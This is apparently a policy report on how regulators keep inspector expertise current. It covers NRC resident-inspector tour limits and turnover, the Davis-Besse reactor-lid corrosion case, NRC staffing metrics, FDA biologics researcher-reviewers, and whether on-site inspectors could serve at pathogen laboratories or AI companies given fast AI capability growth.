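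The bigger problem with the table is its assumption that residents complete their tours. In November 1997 junior residents had been at their current site for an average of 1.36 years, down from 1.79 in April 1994, and senior residents for 2.13 years, down from 2.33. These are times served so far, so completed tours would have been longer. But if everyone served five years and arrivals were evenly spread, both averages would have been about two and a half years. The average junior resident was still within the one to two years it takes to learn a plant.

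The rate at which the programme lost resident inspectors roughly doubled between fiscal years 1994 and 1997, from 11.0 per cent (19 inspectors) to 22.3 per cent (39). Seventeen of the 39 left the agency altogether, compared with four in 1994, and only one of the 17 retired. Ten of the 17 were senior residents, more than had left the agency in the previous three years combined.

At a steady loss of 22.3 per cent a year, only about 28 per cent of new residents would still be in the programme after five years. Most would leave before any limit applied to them, so the plants probably lost more experience to turnover than to the limit. The two effects are hard to separate completely. Some of the other 22 people, who took different jobs within the NRC, may have moved because their tours were ending, and some of those who resigned may have done so to avoid a forced move.

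Replacing residents was difficult too. Almost no one inside the agency applied for the vacancies, so it often had to hire from outside. It had a development programme for new residents, but many went to a plant within six months of being hired and finished qualifying on the job. The agency nevertheless halved the programme's staffing for fiscal year 1998.

Experience recovered over the next few years. Residents below senior rank had spent an average of 2.66 years in the programme in November 1997 and 3.90 years in November 2002, according to later NRC figures. The longer limit may have helped, but half of the rise had come by September 1999, when few residents could yet have used it to stay past five years.

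### The move to ten years

In September 2025 the commissioners approved ten-year tours, again because the agency could not fill its posts. Hanson (2025) explained in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that forcing residents to move every seven years made the posts hard to fill and to keep filled. That June, during a hiring freeze, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been advertising for senior residents at seven sites. The September decision, which Safford (2025) recorded in *Staff Requirements*, opened the job to people with physical science degrees as well as engineers. It also let residents work from home for up to three years after a tour so they would not have to move at once.

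The agency's comparison with other employers gives some reason to doubt that longer tours will solve the shortage. The Energy Department sets no limit on tour length for staff stationed at its nuclear facilities, and most stay for their whole careers. It still could not fill all the posts and had to hire contractors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has ten residents at five weapons sites, had trouble recruiting when its guidance, which it did not strictly enforce, was three to five years. It abolished the limit in 2022. Having to move to a remote plant may deter people more than having to leave it after seven years.

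None of the agencies in the comparison was worried about its inspectors' objectivity. This is mild evidence that long postings do little harm, since the Energy Department has had decades to notice a scandal. But an inspector who gradually adopts a site's assumptions does not cause a scandal, and colleagues who share those assumptions will not notice the change.

Residents may be able to stay at one site beyond the ten-year limit. In 2024 the NRC changed its inspection manual so that senior managers could give a resident a second tour at the same site, even immediately after the first. Two consecutive ten-year tours would keep a resident at one plant for twenty years. The manual change came to light when someone complained about a resident who had served a tour at one plant, worked for several years on matters involving the company that ran it, and then taken a second tour at a neighbouring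 plant of the same company. The inspector general found that the posting broke no rule but that the agency's guidance was inconsistent.

The commissioners asked the staff to assess later how the ten-year limit affects recruitment and retention. They did not ask the staff to assess its effect on objectivity.

### Fewer inspection hours from 2026

On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the largest change to reactor inspection in 25 years. Each operating plant keeps at least two residents, but the routine inspection hours that every plant receives will fall by about 38 per cent, according to the NRC (2026). *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reported that a site with two reactors had been getting about 2,012 hours a year from residents and visiting specialists combined. A 38 per cent cut would leave roughly 1,250.

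The agency argues that plants have become safer. King reported that the yearly number of events that could have led towards a serious accident had fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000. Emergency shutdowns had roughly halved, despite a slight recent rise, and since 2015 inspectors had made about 70 per cent fewer significant findings a year than before. Some inspections used many hours and found very little. Companies will spend less time preparing documents and interviews. The NRC promises in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* that the remaining inspections will focus on credible risks.

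The figures for shutdowns and near-accidents are the strongest part of this case, because they do not depend on how hard inspectors look. But they show how plants performed under about 2,000 hours of inspection a year, not how they will perform under 1,250. The count of findings is weaker evidence, because King acknowledged that part of the fall came from changes in how the agency graded security problems. The agency is now also raising the threshold for writing up minor problems, so it will record fewer findings whether or not the plants improve, although companies must still correct every fault.

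Some of the cuts fall on the inspection procedure that produced the most findings, which covers how a company identifies and fixes its own problems. The staff wanted to replace the team inspection with smaller checks. The commissioners kept the team but cut it from four people to two, and its visits from one every two years to one every three, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. This reduces the average number of inspectors sent to a plant each year for this purpose by two-thirds.

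The staff had also proposed a yearly engineering inspection, which would have cut the hours from 280 to 175 a year. At the chairman's urging, the commissioners decided on one every three years instead. The agency will review the new programme after 24 months. If it spreads the inspections evenly, about a third of plants will not yet have had one by then.

Commissioner Crowell voted for the changes but regretted that the staff had abandoned a full review of the indicators the agency uses to track plants' performance. The staff dropped the review after the industry said the agency already had the data it needed. In comments published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Crowell called this "a missed opportunity" to build a system that could also cover new kinds of reactor.

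The effect on the residents' expertise could be good or bad. They will have time to join engineering and emergency-planning inspections that regional staff used to do, which should broaden their skills. But regional specialists will visit less often, and the commissioners want to train those specialists to work on licensing too. In 1980, the agency told Congress that a generalist could oversee a plant because specialists were available to help. A resident with fewer specialists to call is more likely to miss a problem outside their own field. NRC inspectors have missed a serious problem before, the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

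### Residents at pathogen laboratories and AI companies

ExchangeMonitor's *House members seek on-site NRC inspectors at retired nuclear plants* (2025) reports that two members of Congress, Mike Levin and Mike Lawler, said in August 2025 that they would reintroduce a bill to keep a resident at retired plants during decommissioning. The NRC may not post residents at the next generation of reactors, since its staff have not decided whether those reactors need them.

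Stationing inspectors at a pathogen laboratory or an AI company would be a much larger step. There would have to be enough work at the site to justify a full-time inspector. A nuclear plant runs day and night, and the NRC could fill some 2,000 hours a year with planned inspections at each site. Many laboratories that hold select agents are small. Two residents at each of the 230 registered at the end of 2024 would mean 460 inspectors, nearly four times as many as the NRC has and more than eight times as many as the Select Agent Program had in 2017. Posting two to each of the ten largest, which already needed big teams of visiting inspectors, would take only 20.

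Residents would also have to be able to see the hazard. In a nuclear plant, they can watch a pump fail its test. In a laboratory, they could watch technicians kill a batch of spores and check the plates for growth, which inspectors under the Select Agent Program rarely did. Residents would need training to enter the most dangerous rooms. There is little to see in an AI company's office, so a resident there would need access to internal test results, incident reports and plans for training new models, and enough contributory expertise to know which to read.

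That access would have to be required by law. A nuclear company cannot remove its resident inspectors, because its licence depends on the agency that employs them. AISI has no such power over AI companies, and an inspector who stayed only by agreement would have a strong reason to avoid displeasing the company.

Nuclear plants differ from one another but change slowly, so what a resident learns in the first one to two years stays useful for the rest of the tour. If an AI company replaced its main methods every year, a resident who needed one to two years to learn them would never catch up. Knowledge of the people, such as who raises concerns and whether managers listen, would last longer and may be the best reason to station a resident at an AI company.

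The NRC can rotate a resident to any of dozens of other sites. An agency overseeing a handful of AI companies would have to move its residents between direct competitors, which would worry about their secrets, or take them off site work. But several of these companies have offices in San Francisco, where AISI also opened one, so a resident could change companies without moving house. The cost of moving has shaped the NRC's tour limits more than any evidence about objectivity, and an agency without that cost could set much shorter tours.

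In 1974 the NRC tried having two inspectors cover four sites from nearby, an arrangement that might suit both fields better than a resident at each site. Inspectors who lived near a group of laboratories could visit each one every week, often enough to learn how its staff usually work. They would miss some of what happens on the other days, but they would regularly see how other laboratories did the same work. A nuclear resident may see other plants for only one week a year.

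## What on-site inspectors missed at Davis-Besse, and how staffing is now measured

The NRC stationed inspectors at plants to see what visiting inspectors would miss. At Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, the resident inspectors knew for more than three years about signs that acid was eating away part of the reactor, but they did not know what the signs meant. In March 2002 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's steel lid. It went through all 6.63 inches of the steel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressurised water. The NRC investigated its own part in this in its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, which it finished that September. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, called the hole the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor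 since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

### How the lid corroded

Davis-Besse's reactor heats water inside a steel vessel at about 2,150 pounds per square inch, roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The vessel's lid is 18 feet across, and 69 metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through it. They hold the control rods that slow or stop the nuclear reaction. The water contains boric acid because boron absorbs neutrons, which also helps control the reaction.

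Inside the vessel, a stainless steel lining protects the carbon steel from the acid. The nozzles, though, are made of a nickel alloy that can crack with age. When hot water escapes through a crack, it usually flashes to steam and leaves dry white crystals, which barely corrode steel. But if the surface stays wet, the acid becomes concentrated and can eat through as much as four inches of carbon steel a year. At that rate, it would get through the lid in about 20 months.

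A leak can do this while barely registering on the plant's instruments. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, or 36 gallons a day. The NRC banned any leak through the vessel, but it allowed leaks of up to a gallon a minute, 40 times the nozzle's rate, from sources the operator could not identify.

Workers found the hole in the reactor lid by accident while repairing a cracked nozzle. As they withdrew their machine, the nozzle tipped to one side, although more than six inches of steel should have held it upright. The lining beneath the hole was three-sixteenths of an inch thick and had started to bulge and crack. If it had burst, water would have poured out of the reactor, and the emergency systems would have had to keep the fuel from melting. In 2004 the NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid would have lasted another two to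 13 months.

### What the residents could see

The plant's unidentified leakage was about 0.06 gallons a minute until mid-1998, when it rose to as much as 0.8. Most of the increase came from a relief valve, which FirstEnergy repaired in 1999. Afterwards the leakage settled between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute, two and a half to four times the old level.

Meanwhile, boric acid was spreading through the air of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. It coated the air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, and staff cleaned them 28 times between then and May 2001. It also clogged the radiation monitors' filters, which staff had been changing once a month and now sometimes had to change every day.

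In 1999 the filters began to collect a reddish-brown powder. A laboratory identified it as iron oxide, or rust, and suggested it had probably come from a very small steam leak. Boric acid contains no iron, so the acid had to be corroding steel somewhere in the building. FirstEnergy brought in four portable air-filtration units to catch the particles and said it would look for the source during the next refuelling shutdown.

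During that shutdown, in spring 2000, staff found about 15 gallons of deposits that had run down from the lid, in places an inch and a half thick. Their report described the material as "red/brown" and included photographs. They washed the lid but did not remove all the deposits, and the plant restarted on schedule.

The NRC task force concluded that three facts together would have revealed the problem. Water had been leaking for years from a source nobody could find, carbon steel was corroding somewhere, and deposits had appeared on the lid at three refuellings in a row. The resident inspectors knew most or all of this by the spring of 2000.

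### Access without recognition

The senior resident learned of the deposits at the start of the 2000 shutdown. He thought them insignificant, did not follow them up and did not tell his supervisor. He later remembered white crystals, but not many, and was not sure which of the company's reports he had read. A FirstEnergy official told GAO that he had shown the photographs to one of the two residents. That resident did not remember them, but said they would not have worried him at the time because he didn't know what rust mixed with boric acid might indicate. Both residents assumed the company would clean the lid before restarting.

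None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had been trained in boric acid corrosion or nozzle cracking. The senior resident did have some experience with boric acid corrosion. He had carried out the NRC's special inspection after the acid attacked the nuts on a valve at the plant in 1998, dissolving one completely and another almost completely. The inspection left him with a good opinion of the company's plans to control corrosion, which was one reason he trusted the company to deal with the lid. The NRC never checked whether the company had put all of those plans into effect.

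Someone who understood corrosion would have asked where the iron was coming from, and might also have doubted FirstEnergy's explanations for the boric acid. The company first blamed the relief valve, but the valve released steam, which carries much less boron than the water does. It also blamed leaking joints above the lid, although its own inspection in 1999 had found none. NRC staff did not question either explanation closely enough to see the flaw. The resident inspectors could go anywhere in the plant and read any report, but they lacked what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise in corrosion, so they didn't know enough to ask awkward questions.

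Some of the company's own engineers understood what the colour meant. One of them gave a talk about the damaged valve at an industry workshop, and the last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" The talk took place in May 2001, ten months before the discovery.

### What headquarters knew

The resident inspectors could have called a specialist, but only if something had struck them as odd. The NRC had relevant knowledge that never reached them. Some of its staff knew of tests in which leaking nozzles produced corrosion of about four inches a year, but most did not. The regional inspector who oversaw the company's work on the lid in 2000 told GAO that he was unaware of the NRC's bulletins and letters on boric acid, although the agency issues only a few such documents a year. Regional officials and a resident inspector said that the agency's technical reports were too long and detailed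 to read in the time they had.

Headquarters had also considered this danger and dismissed it. In 1993 the industry argued that if a leaking nozzle began to corrode a lid, plant staff would notice the deposits long before the damage became serious. The NRC agreed without checking whether plants could inspect their lids properly. At Davis-Besse, staff had to look through openings that measured five inches by seven. The company planned to cut larger ones but postponed the work at least 11 times.

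In 1991 the NRC wrote a procedure for inspecting how plants controlled boric acid. It was optional, and inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. In September 2001 the agency cancelled it for lack of use, less than six months before FirstEnergy found the hole.

Other countries drew different conclusions from similar evidence. After a nozzle cracked at a French plant in 1991, France required operators to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling. Japan replaced the lids it considered most at risk before any had cracked. The American assumption was therefore a choice, and a regulator with more corrosion specialists might have chosen differently.

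### Vacant posts

Davis-Besse was also short of inspectors. From November 1998 to October 1999, when the filters were clogging fastest, it had one resident inspector instead of two. The NRC spent 1,422 inspection hours there in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at the region's other single-reactor plants. The regional office had no senior engineer assigned to the plant for most of the year to June 1998, and again from September 1999 to May 2000. Both gaps included a refuelling. For a time, the manager responsible for Davis-Besse was also dealing with a plant that had been shut since 1996 over safety problems.

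Two successive residents arrived before they were certified as reactor inspectors. The first later became the senior resident who dismissed the deposits. An uncertified resident can inspect only some areas, and the senior resident has to spend time training the newcomer. Regional managers had accepted this because the posts would otherwise have stayed empty for longer.

GAO doubted that full staffing would have changed the outcome. The company wrote several hundred problem reports a month, and inspectors could follow up only those that seemed important. The dates support GAO's doubt, because both resident posts were filled again by spring 2000, when the evidence on the lid was clearest, and the residents still did not act on it. A third untrained inspector would probably have overlooked it too. The vacancies may have mattered more in 1999, when an inspector with more time could have pursued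 the rust in the filters.

### A plant with a good name

The NRC gave Davis-Besse less attention because it regarded the plant as a good performer. Most of the time in regional meetings went to troubled plants. In 2001 a team came to check how well the company dealt with its own problems, and chose which reports to examine from a list of short summaries. The team did not select the report about the lid, whose summary mentioned boric acid leaking from some holes but not its colour, its quantity or the photographs.

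The rating partly sustained itself, since inspectors usually record fewer faults at a plant they inspect less. Good inspection work could even improve the plant's rating. In December 1998 a resident inspector questioned the company's plan to repair a leaking valve without removing the insulation around it. The company then removed the insulation and found a second leak, which extended about three-quarters of the way round a joint. The summary of the inspection report praised the company for its efforts but didn't mention that the inspector had prompted them.

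FirstEnergy also gave misleading accounts of the lid's condition. A staff newsletter in April 2000 announced that workers had cleaned it successfully, and the company's internal auditors praised the cleaning without looking at the lid or the videotapes. In late 2001, when the NRC asked about cracked nozzles, managers showed the agency still images of clean nozzles. They admitted that some deposits remained but did not describe their amount or colour.

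The NRC told GAO that it has to rely heavily on operators for complete and accurate information. That is a fair defence of what it did in the last few months before the damage was found. The NRC task force thought that accurate answers in autumn 2001 might have exposed the damage a few months earlier. But by then the corrosion had been going on for years, and the company had not hidden the clogged filters, the rust or the original report on the deposits.

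### Capture or ignorance

The resident inspectors' conduct looks much more like ignorance than capture. They described the leak and its effects in five consecutive inspection reports in 1999, and the agency penalised the company for the corroded valve that year. An inspector protecting the company would have had little reason to record the rust. The company's managers misjudged the danger too, and the two-year shutdown that followed cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

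Headquarters is a more plausible case of capture than the resident inspectors, because it had come to share the industry's assumptions. In 1993 it accepted the industry's view of nozzle cracks without testing it. The headquarters staff who accepted that view did not work beside plant staff every day, so rotating residents more often would not have helped. A newcomer with the same training would have made the same assumption.

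The strongest evidence of favouritism concerns the final months. In August 2001 the NRC asked plants like Davis-Besse to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling the next spring. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. It estimated the added risk of core damage at about one in 18,500 a year, above the level it generally accepted. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to save the company money. The agency disputed this, and GAO could not settle the matter from the records because the NRC had not documented how it decided. The staff who made the decision were weighing the risk of cracked nozzles and did not know about the hole.

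### How the NRC now measures its inspectors

The task force recommended that the NRC train inspectors in boric acid corrosion, and the NRC did so. The task force also asked for measures of resident inspector staffing, with a minimum level. The NRC now rates itself green, yellow or red each year on 17 measures, three of which concern whether it has the right inspectors in place.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cites the Davis-Besse report as part of the basis for its measure of qualified inspectors. Under the definitions in NRC (2020), the agency is rated green for up to three failures, yellow for four or five, and red for six or more. The 2023 definitions apply the same limits to the week that resident inspectors spend at another site each year. In 2017, the NRC wanted staffing in every region to be at least 90 per cent, and it now reports how many individual resident offices fall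 below that level.

| Measure | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent residents in post | Yellow | Yellow |
| Inspectors fully qualified | Green | Yellow |
| Residents' week at another site | Green | Red |

The 2023 grades come from NRC's *Calendar Year 2023 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report*. The government shutdown that disrupted residents' visits to other sites in 2025 also lowered the grade for qualifications, and Aird expects both measures to return to green in 2026. The staffing measure had already been yellow or red for several years running, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Releases 2023 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Results* (2024). Staffing is slowly improving. Nine resident offices were short in 2024, according to NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2024* (2025), and seven were short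 in 2025, about one in eight of the sites that have residents.

If the percentage counts the days on which each post has a permanent holder, an office with two posts drops below 90 per cent once one of them has been empty for more than 73 days in a year. On that basis, Davis-Besse would have scored about 60 per cent in 1999, so the measure would have shown the vacancy even with temporary cover from other sites.

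### Tracking recruitment and experience

The agency also collects more detailed data, set out in NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024). Regional offices record how long each post stayed vacant, why the last resident left, how many temporary staff covered the gap and how many qualified people applied. They also report how often they had to readvertise a post for lack of qualified applicants, and how many residents have exceptions to the limits on tour length.

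For each resident inspector, the NRC counts years at the agency, years as a resident, years at the current site and relevant years elsewhere, such as in the navy's nuclear programme. It counts these as of 31 December and leaves out any post that is vacant or has only temporary cover. The average can therefore be high even when some sites have no permanent resident. Counting each empty post as zero would better measure how much experience the sites have.

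Resident inspectors who leave can fill in an anonymous survey about their reasons. Most of the options are ordinary, such as pay, childcare or a long commute, but one is that management "promotes industry over adequate safety". The survey is therefore one of the few ways the agency might get a warning of regulatory capture from its own inspectors. A rise in the number choosing that option would deserve attention even if turnover stayed low.

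These figures have no thresholds that would automatically prompt action. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not publish the underlying spreadsheets, but it reports a summary to its commissioners. The 2025 version of its rules made that report yearly instead of every three years, which should help because staff are leaving faster. In mid-2025 the NRC expected about 10.8 per cent of its whole staff to leave that fiscal year, more than in previous years.

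### Asking the residents

Another way to find gaps is to ask inspectors about them. For the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Survey of NRC's Support Provided to Resident Inspectors* (2014), auditors asked all 144 resident inspectors to respond to 17 statements in March 2013, and 79 replied. The table gives the answers most relevant to expertise, with the statements shortened.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
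|---|---|---|---|
| I have had adequate continuous training | 79% | 9% | 13% |
| The qualification process is well designed | 66% | 22% | 13% |
| I get timely, high-quality help with technical questions | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| The agency considers expertise when assigning residents to sites | 54% | 27% | 19% |
| I can easily find the right person at headquarters | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| I get timely, high-quality help with regulatory questions | 52% | 33% | 16% |

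Residents were much happier with their training than with their access to specialists. The NRC's case for using generalists depends on that access, but eleven years after Davis-Besse, one resident in five said that it was not easy to find a specialist. In written comments, one complained of "too many coordinators and not enough regulatory/technical experts". Another said that the supposed expert sometimes had little experience of the subject.

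Nearly half the resident inspectors did not reply, and they may have been more or less content than those who did. The agency answered that residents already had regular contact with their managers, many of whom had once been residents. The inspector general still recommended a formal way of collecting residents' views, because a resident in Florida and one in Michigan might have the same problem without them or their managers realizing it.

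The figure for training is the hardest to interpret, because inspectors who have never heard of a kind of corrosion can't report that gap the way they can report unreturned calls. The residents at Davis-Besse might well have agreed in 2000 that their training was adequate. When the NRC Office of the Inspector General judged the agency effective at retaining staff in 2024, it relied on surveys of employees, residents and departing staff. Surveys are a sensible way to study why people stay, but a poor way to test what inspectors would notice.

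### Testing for recognition

Counts of posts, certificates and years have the same limitation. The NRC's manual includes a sample entry for a resident inspector with 29.6 years of experience, 4.6 of them at the current site, but no column for the subjects the inspector knows. Such an inspector could meet every standard and still mistake red-brown deposits for a cleaning problem.

An agency could directly test whether inspectors recognize warning signs by giving them the records of a real failure with the outcome removed. A nuclear inspector might get a year of filter-change records, the operator's explanation, and a laboratory report that mentions rust. An inspector of pathogen laboratories might get the records of a batch of anthrax spores that turned out to be alive. Examiners would check whether the inspector asked where the rust came from, or how much of the batch the laboratory had tested.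 They would need obscure cases, since every nuclear inspector has now heard of Davis-Besse. They would also need some files from sites where nothing was wrong, or inspectors would learn to raise the alarm every time.

The commissioners took a small step towards this in March 2026. They told staff to consider a formal process for checking whether inspectors' training leaves gaps in their knowledge, using feedback from inspectors and comparisons with other regulators, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The comparisons are more likely than the feedback to reveal something the agency has never thought to teach. In the 1990s, the NRC would have learned more from studying how France inspected its nozzles than from any survey of its own resident inspectors.

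## Keeping expertise current in a fast-moving field

An inspector who can recognise every known warning sign today may miss a new one in five years. Expertise can be lost or become outdated in three ways. People forget skills they have stopped using, so a microbiologist who has spent a decade inspecting laboratories may no longer be sure how long damaged spores take to recover. The field can also change, so that what someone remembers correctly about laboratory work is out of date. And an agency can lose the people or the office that held its institutional knowledge, even if everyone who remains is well trained.

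The most damaging of these problems varies by field. Before Davis-Besse, some NRC staff knew how fast boric acid could corrode steel, but the agency had lost track of that knowledge. People who test AI models are more likely to remember what they learned but be wrong about what the newest model can do.

### How fast the fields move

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025) timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to models. A model's "time horizon" is how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities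 are improving rapidly...*). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report it was up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks.

AISI measures a similar horizon for hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

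The table shows how much longer the tasks would become at each rate over the 148 days the NRC took on average to make a job offer, over a two-year posting, and over the three years between a resident inspector's refresher courses.

| Doubling time | 148 days | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.5 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 2 times | 34 times | 200 times |
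| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 2.5 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

METR and AISI use different tasks, so the last row does not prove that progress sped up again after February. But an official who used AISI's first estimate to plan a two-year posting would have expected an eightfold change over that period, and three months later AISI's own figures implied a 32-fold change.

These numbers measure how much the technology changes, and are a poor guide to how much of an official's knowledge goes out of date. Someone who left AI testing two years ago would still know how to design a fair test, and how to tell a model that cannot do a task from one that received poor instructions. But their sense of which tasks are too hard for a model would no longer be reliable, and safety decisions often depend on it. For example, an agency that believes no model can break into a well-defended network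 will not ask companies how they would stop one from doing so.

Nobody has a comparable figure for microbiology or reactor engineering, but reactors clearly change slowly and pathogen research moves faster. A refresher course every three years is a reasonable way to keep up with reactors, but even inspectors with doctorates need regular training in new techniques for pathogen research.

### Courses, conferences and recruits

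Refresher training works best for restoring forgotten skills. An inspector who has not seen a particular pump fail for years can recover the skill by practising on a simulator. Training works much less well when the field has changed, because instructors have to notice and learn the new material before they can teach it. In a field where task lengths grow a thousandfold between courses, training would have to be much more frequent, more like a weekly seminar.

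Conferences can bring in knowledge that an agency did not know it lacked. A Science Board subcommittee at the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined research at the agency's biologics centre. Its report, *Review of the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) Research Programs* (2017), recommended giving staff enough time and money to attend conferences. It also warned that research, conferences and peer review are likely to be among the first activities to suffer when other work piles up. The pathogen inspectors likewise rarely had time for outside courses.

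Even an official who attends every conference hears mostly about finished work. The subcommittee wanted the biologics centre to learn about products before companies asked to test them on people, and suggested that it sponsor workshops with companies on emerging science. The delay matters more in frontier AI, since a company may have been using a model internally for some time before anyone outside hears of it.

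Recruits arrive with current knowledge, but it begins to go out of date when they join. Suppose an agency gave every specialist a two-year fixed-term post and spread the arrivals evenly. On average, its specialists would have left their field a year ago, and it would have to replace half of them every year. If it started recruiting only when someone left and took 148 days to fill each post, about one post in six would be empty at any time. It could avoid some of these vacancies by recruiting early, since it would know when each term ended, but it would still lose what each person had learned about the agency and the organisations it oversees.

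Regulators can keep permanent staff current by sending them to work elsewhere for a while. The FDA's subcommittee suggested sabbaticals in university laboratories and two-way staff exchanges with the National Institutes of Health, the CDC and military research agencies. A reviewer who spends six months at a university comes back knowing both the new methods and the agency's old decisions. But somebody else has to do the reviewer's work in the meantime, and a short-staffed agency will keep postponing the sabbatical.

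### The FDA's researcher-reviewers

The Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which reviews vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies, has a more permanent arrangement. Unlike the other agencies discussed here, it mainly judges products that companies want to test on patients or sell to them, rather than whether a laboratory is safe for its neighbours. But its staff also have to assess new biology that the applicants know better than they do.

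For more than 75 years, some of the centre's scientists have both run their own laboratories and reviewed applications, according to FDA's *Science & Research (Biologics)*. On review teams, they examine the scientific reasoning behind a product and how the company makes it and tests its quality, while other specialists handle toxicology, clinical trials and statistics. This puts bench experience where it is most likely to help. For example, a scientist who has looked for stray viruses in the cells used to make vaccines will have some idea which ones a manufacturer's test could miss.

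Principal investigators and their staff at CBER spend up to about half their time on review and the rest on research and other work, according to *Overview of CBER Research Programs*, a presentation by Elkins, the centre's associate director for science. The presentation, which uses data from 2021, lists about 150 laboratories and more than 500 research staff. Elkins's *Overview of CBER Research and Site Visits*, from around the same period, puts the staff at about 425. Some are permanent and others are research fellows on temporary appointments.

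The blood office's response to the Zika virus shows what research can add. Manufacturers needed to know whether their tests would detect the virus in donated blood, so the office's scientists made a reference standard from the virus's genetic material. Manufacturers used it to check their tests, and it came into use nationwide. Because the scientists had made the standard themselves, they were well placed to judge whether a test was good enough.

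Research also helps the centre recruit. The subcommittee noted that industry pays much more than the FDA and that universities offer great intellectual challenges, so candidates need to know they will have time and money for interesting work. AISI makes a similar offer to AI researchers.

The centre also checks whether its own experts are up to date. Managers review each project every year, and outside scientists visit every four years to judge the quality of each laboratory's work and plans, taking into account the time its staff have spent on regulation. The NRC's yearly measures cover the number of vacancies and qualifications, but do not include an outside engineer's assessment of whether an inspector still knows the subject.

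### How good the evidence for the model is

The subcommittee called the researcher-reviewer model "extraordinarily effective" and recommended that the FDA support it strongly. Its 13 members, one of whom left partway through, were mostly academic and hospital scientists. They based their judgement on teleconferences, written material from the centre and a one-day visit. They were able to judge the research, for example by the blood office's 296 peer-reviewed papers in five years and more than $19 million of outside funding.

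Papers and grants show that scientists are current in their field, which is much of the model's purpose, but not that they find more faults in applications than full-time reviewers would. The FDA had asked the subcommittee how the research supported regulation, not whether the centre would regulate worse without it. Three members worked for drug companies and could describe what it is like to deal with a well-informed reviewer, though their employers also had an interest in reviewers who work quickly.

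The FDA has not always protected the model. In 2002 it decided to move most product reviews from its biologics centre to its drug centre (Pink Sheet, *CDER Review “Consistency” Is One Theme Of FDA Reorganization*, 2002). A former division director at the biologics centre warned that the move could slow reviews by reducing the emphasis on staff research (Pink Sheet, *CBER/CDER Reorganization Will Lengthen Reviews, Ex-FDAer Warns HHS*, 2002). The move offered a natural comparison between the two ways of working, but review times would be a poor basis for it, since a reviewer may be slow from not understanding a product or from understanding it well enough to have found a problem.

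Bench experience can also narrow a reviewer's outlook. The subcommittee told the vaccine office that it should consider new techniques from outside even when its own investigators could not carry them out. An expert in one way of testing a vaccine may trust that method too much. A regulator of AI models could likewise give too much weight to tests its own staff had built.

### The biologics centre since 2025

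The FDA's biologics centre lost a net 224 employees in the 2025 fiscal year, after gaining 105 the year before (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). The agency as a whole laid off nearly 1,900 people, and more than 1,200 took early retirement. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, Marty Makary, who then ran the agency, said the layoffs had included no scientific reviewers or inspectors. He said they had mainly affected administrators in areas such as personnel, contracts, budgeting and travel.

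Makary's statement is only partly reassuring. It covered layoffs, and he acknowledged that the agency was hiring scientists to replace some who might have retired early. Laboratories also depend on administrators, and a researcher-reviewer who cannot get a contract signed or a trip arranged will find it harder to do research or meet other scientists. The published totals do not show how many of the 224 worked in laboratories.

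Senior posts were unsettled too. The centre's organisation chart for 28 May 2026 listed an acting centre director, acting heads of the offices covering therapeutic products and biostatistics, and one office with no director (FDA, 2026). In September the FDA made Karim Mikhail the centre's permanent director, after almost two years of turnover in the agency's top ranks (Jensen, 2026, *FDA gains ‘continuity’ as Mikhail, Davis named permanent CBER, CDER leaders*). In November the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs and was rebuilding its drug and biologics staff (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

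The researcher-reviewer model still formally exists, and the centre's website described it in May 2026. The main risk is that it shrinks without anyone deciding to end it. Because applications have deadlines and most research does not, managers who are short of reviewers will ask scientists to spend more of their week reviewing. Makary told legislators that the FDA was on track to meet its review targets. The agency could keep meeting those targets for years while its scientists fell behind their field, because most applications resemble earlier ones. The lost expertise would start to matter when a company submitted something truly new.

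### Learning by testing AI models

AISI's staff keep up with AI by testing it. In its first two years, AISI tested more than 30 of the most advanced systems for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. It has concentrated on models it expected to match or surpass the best available, so its staff get most of their practice where their knowledge would otherwise go out of date fastest.

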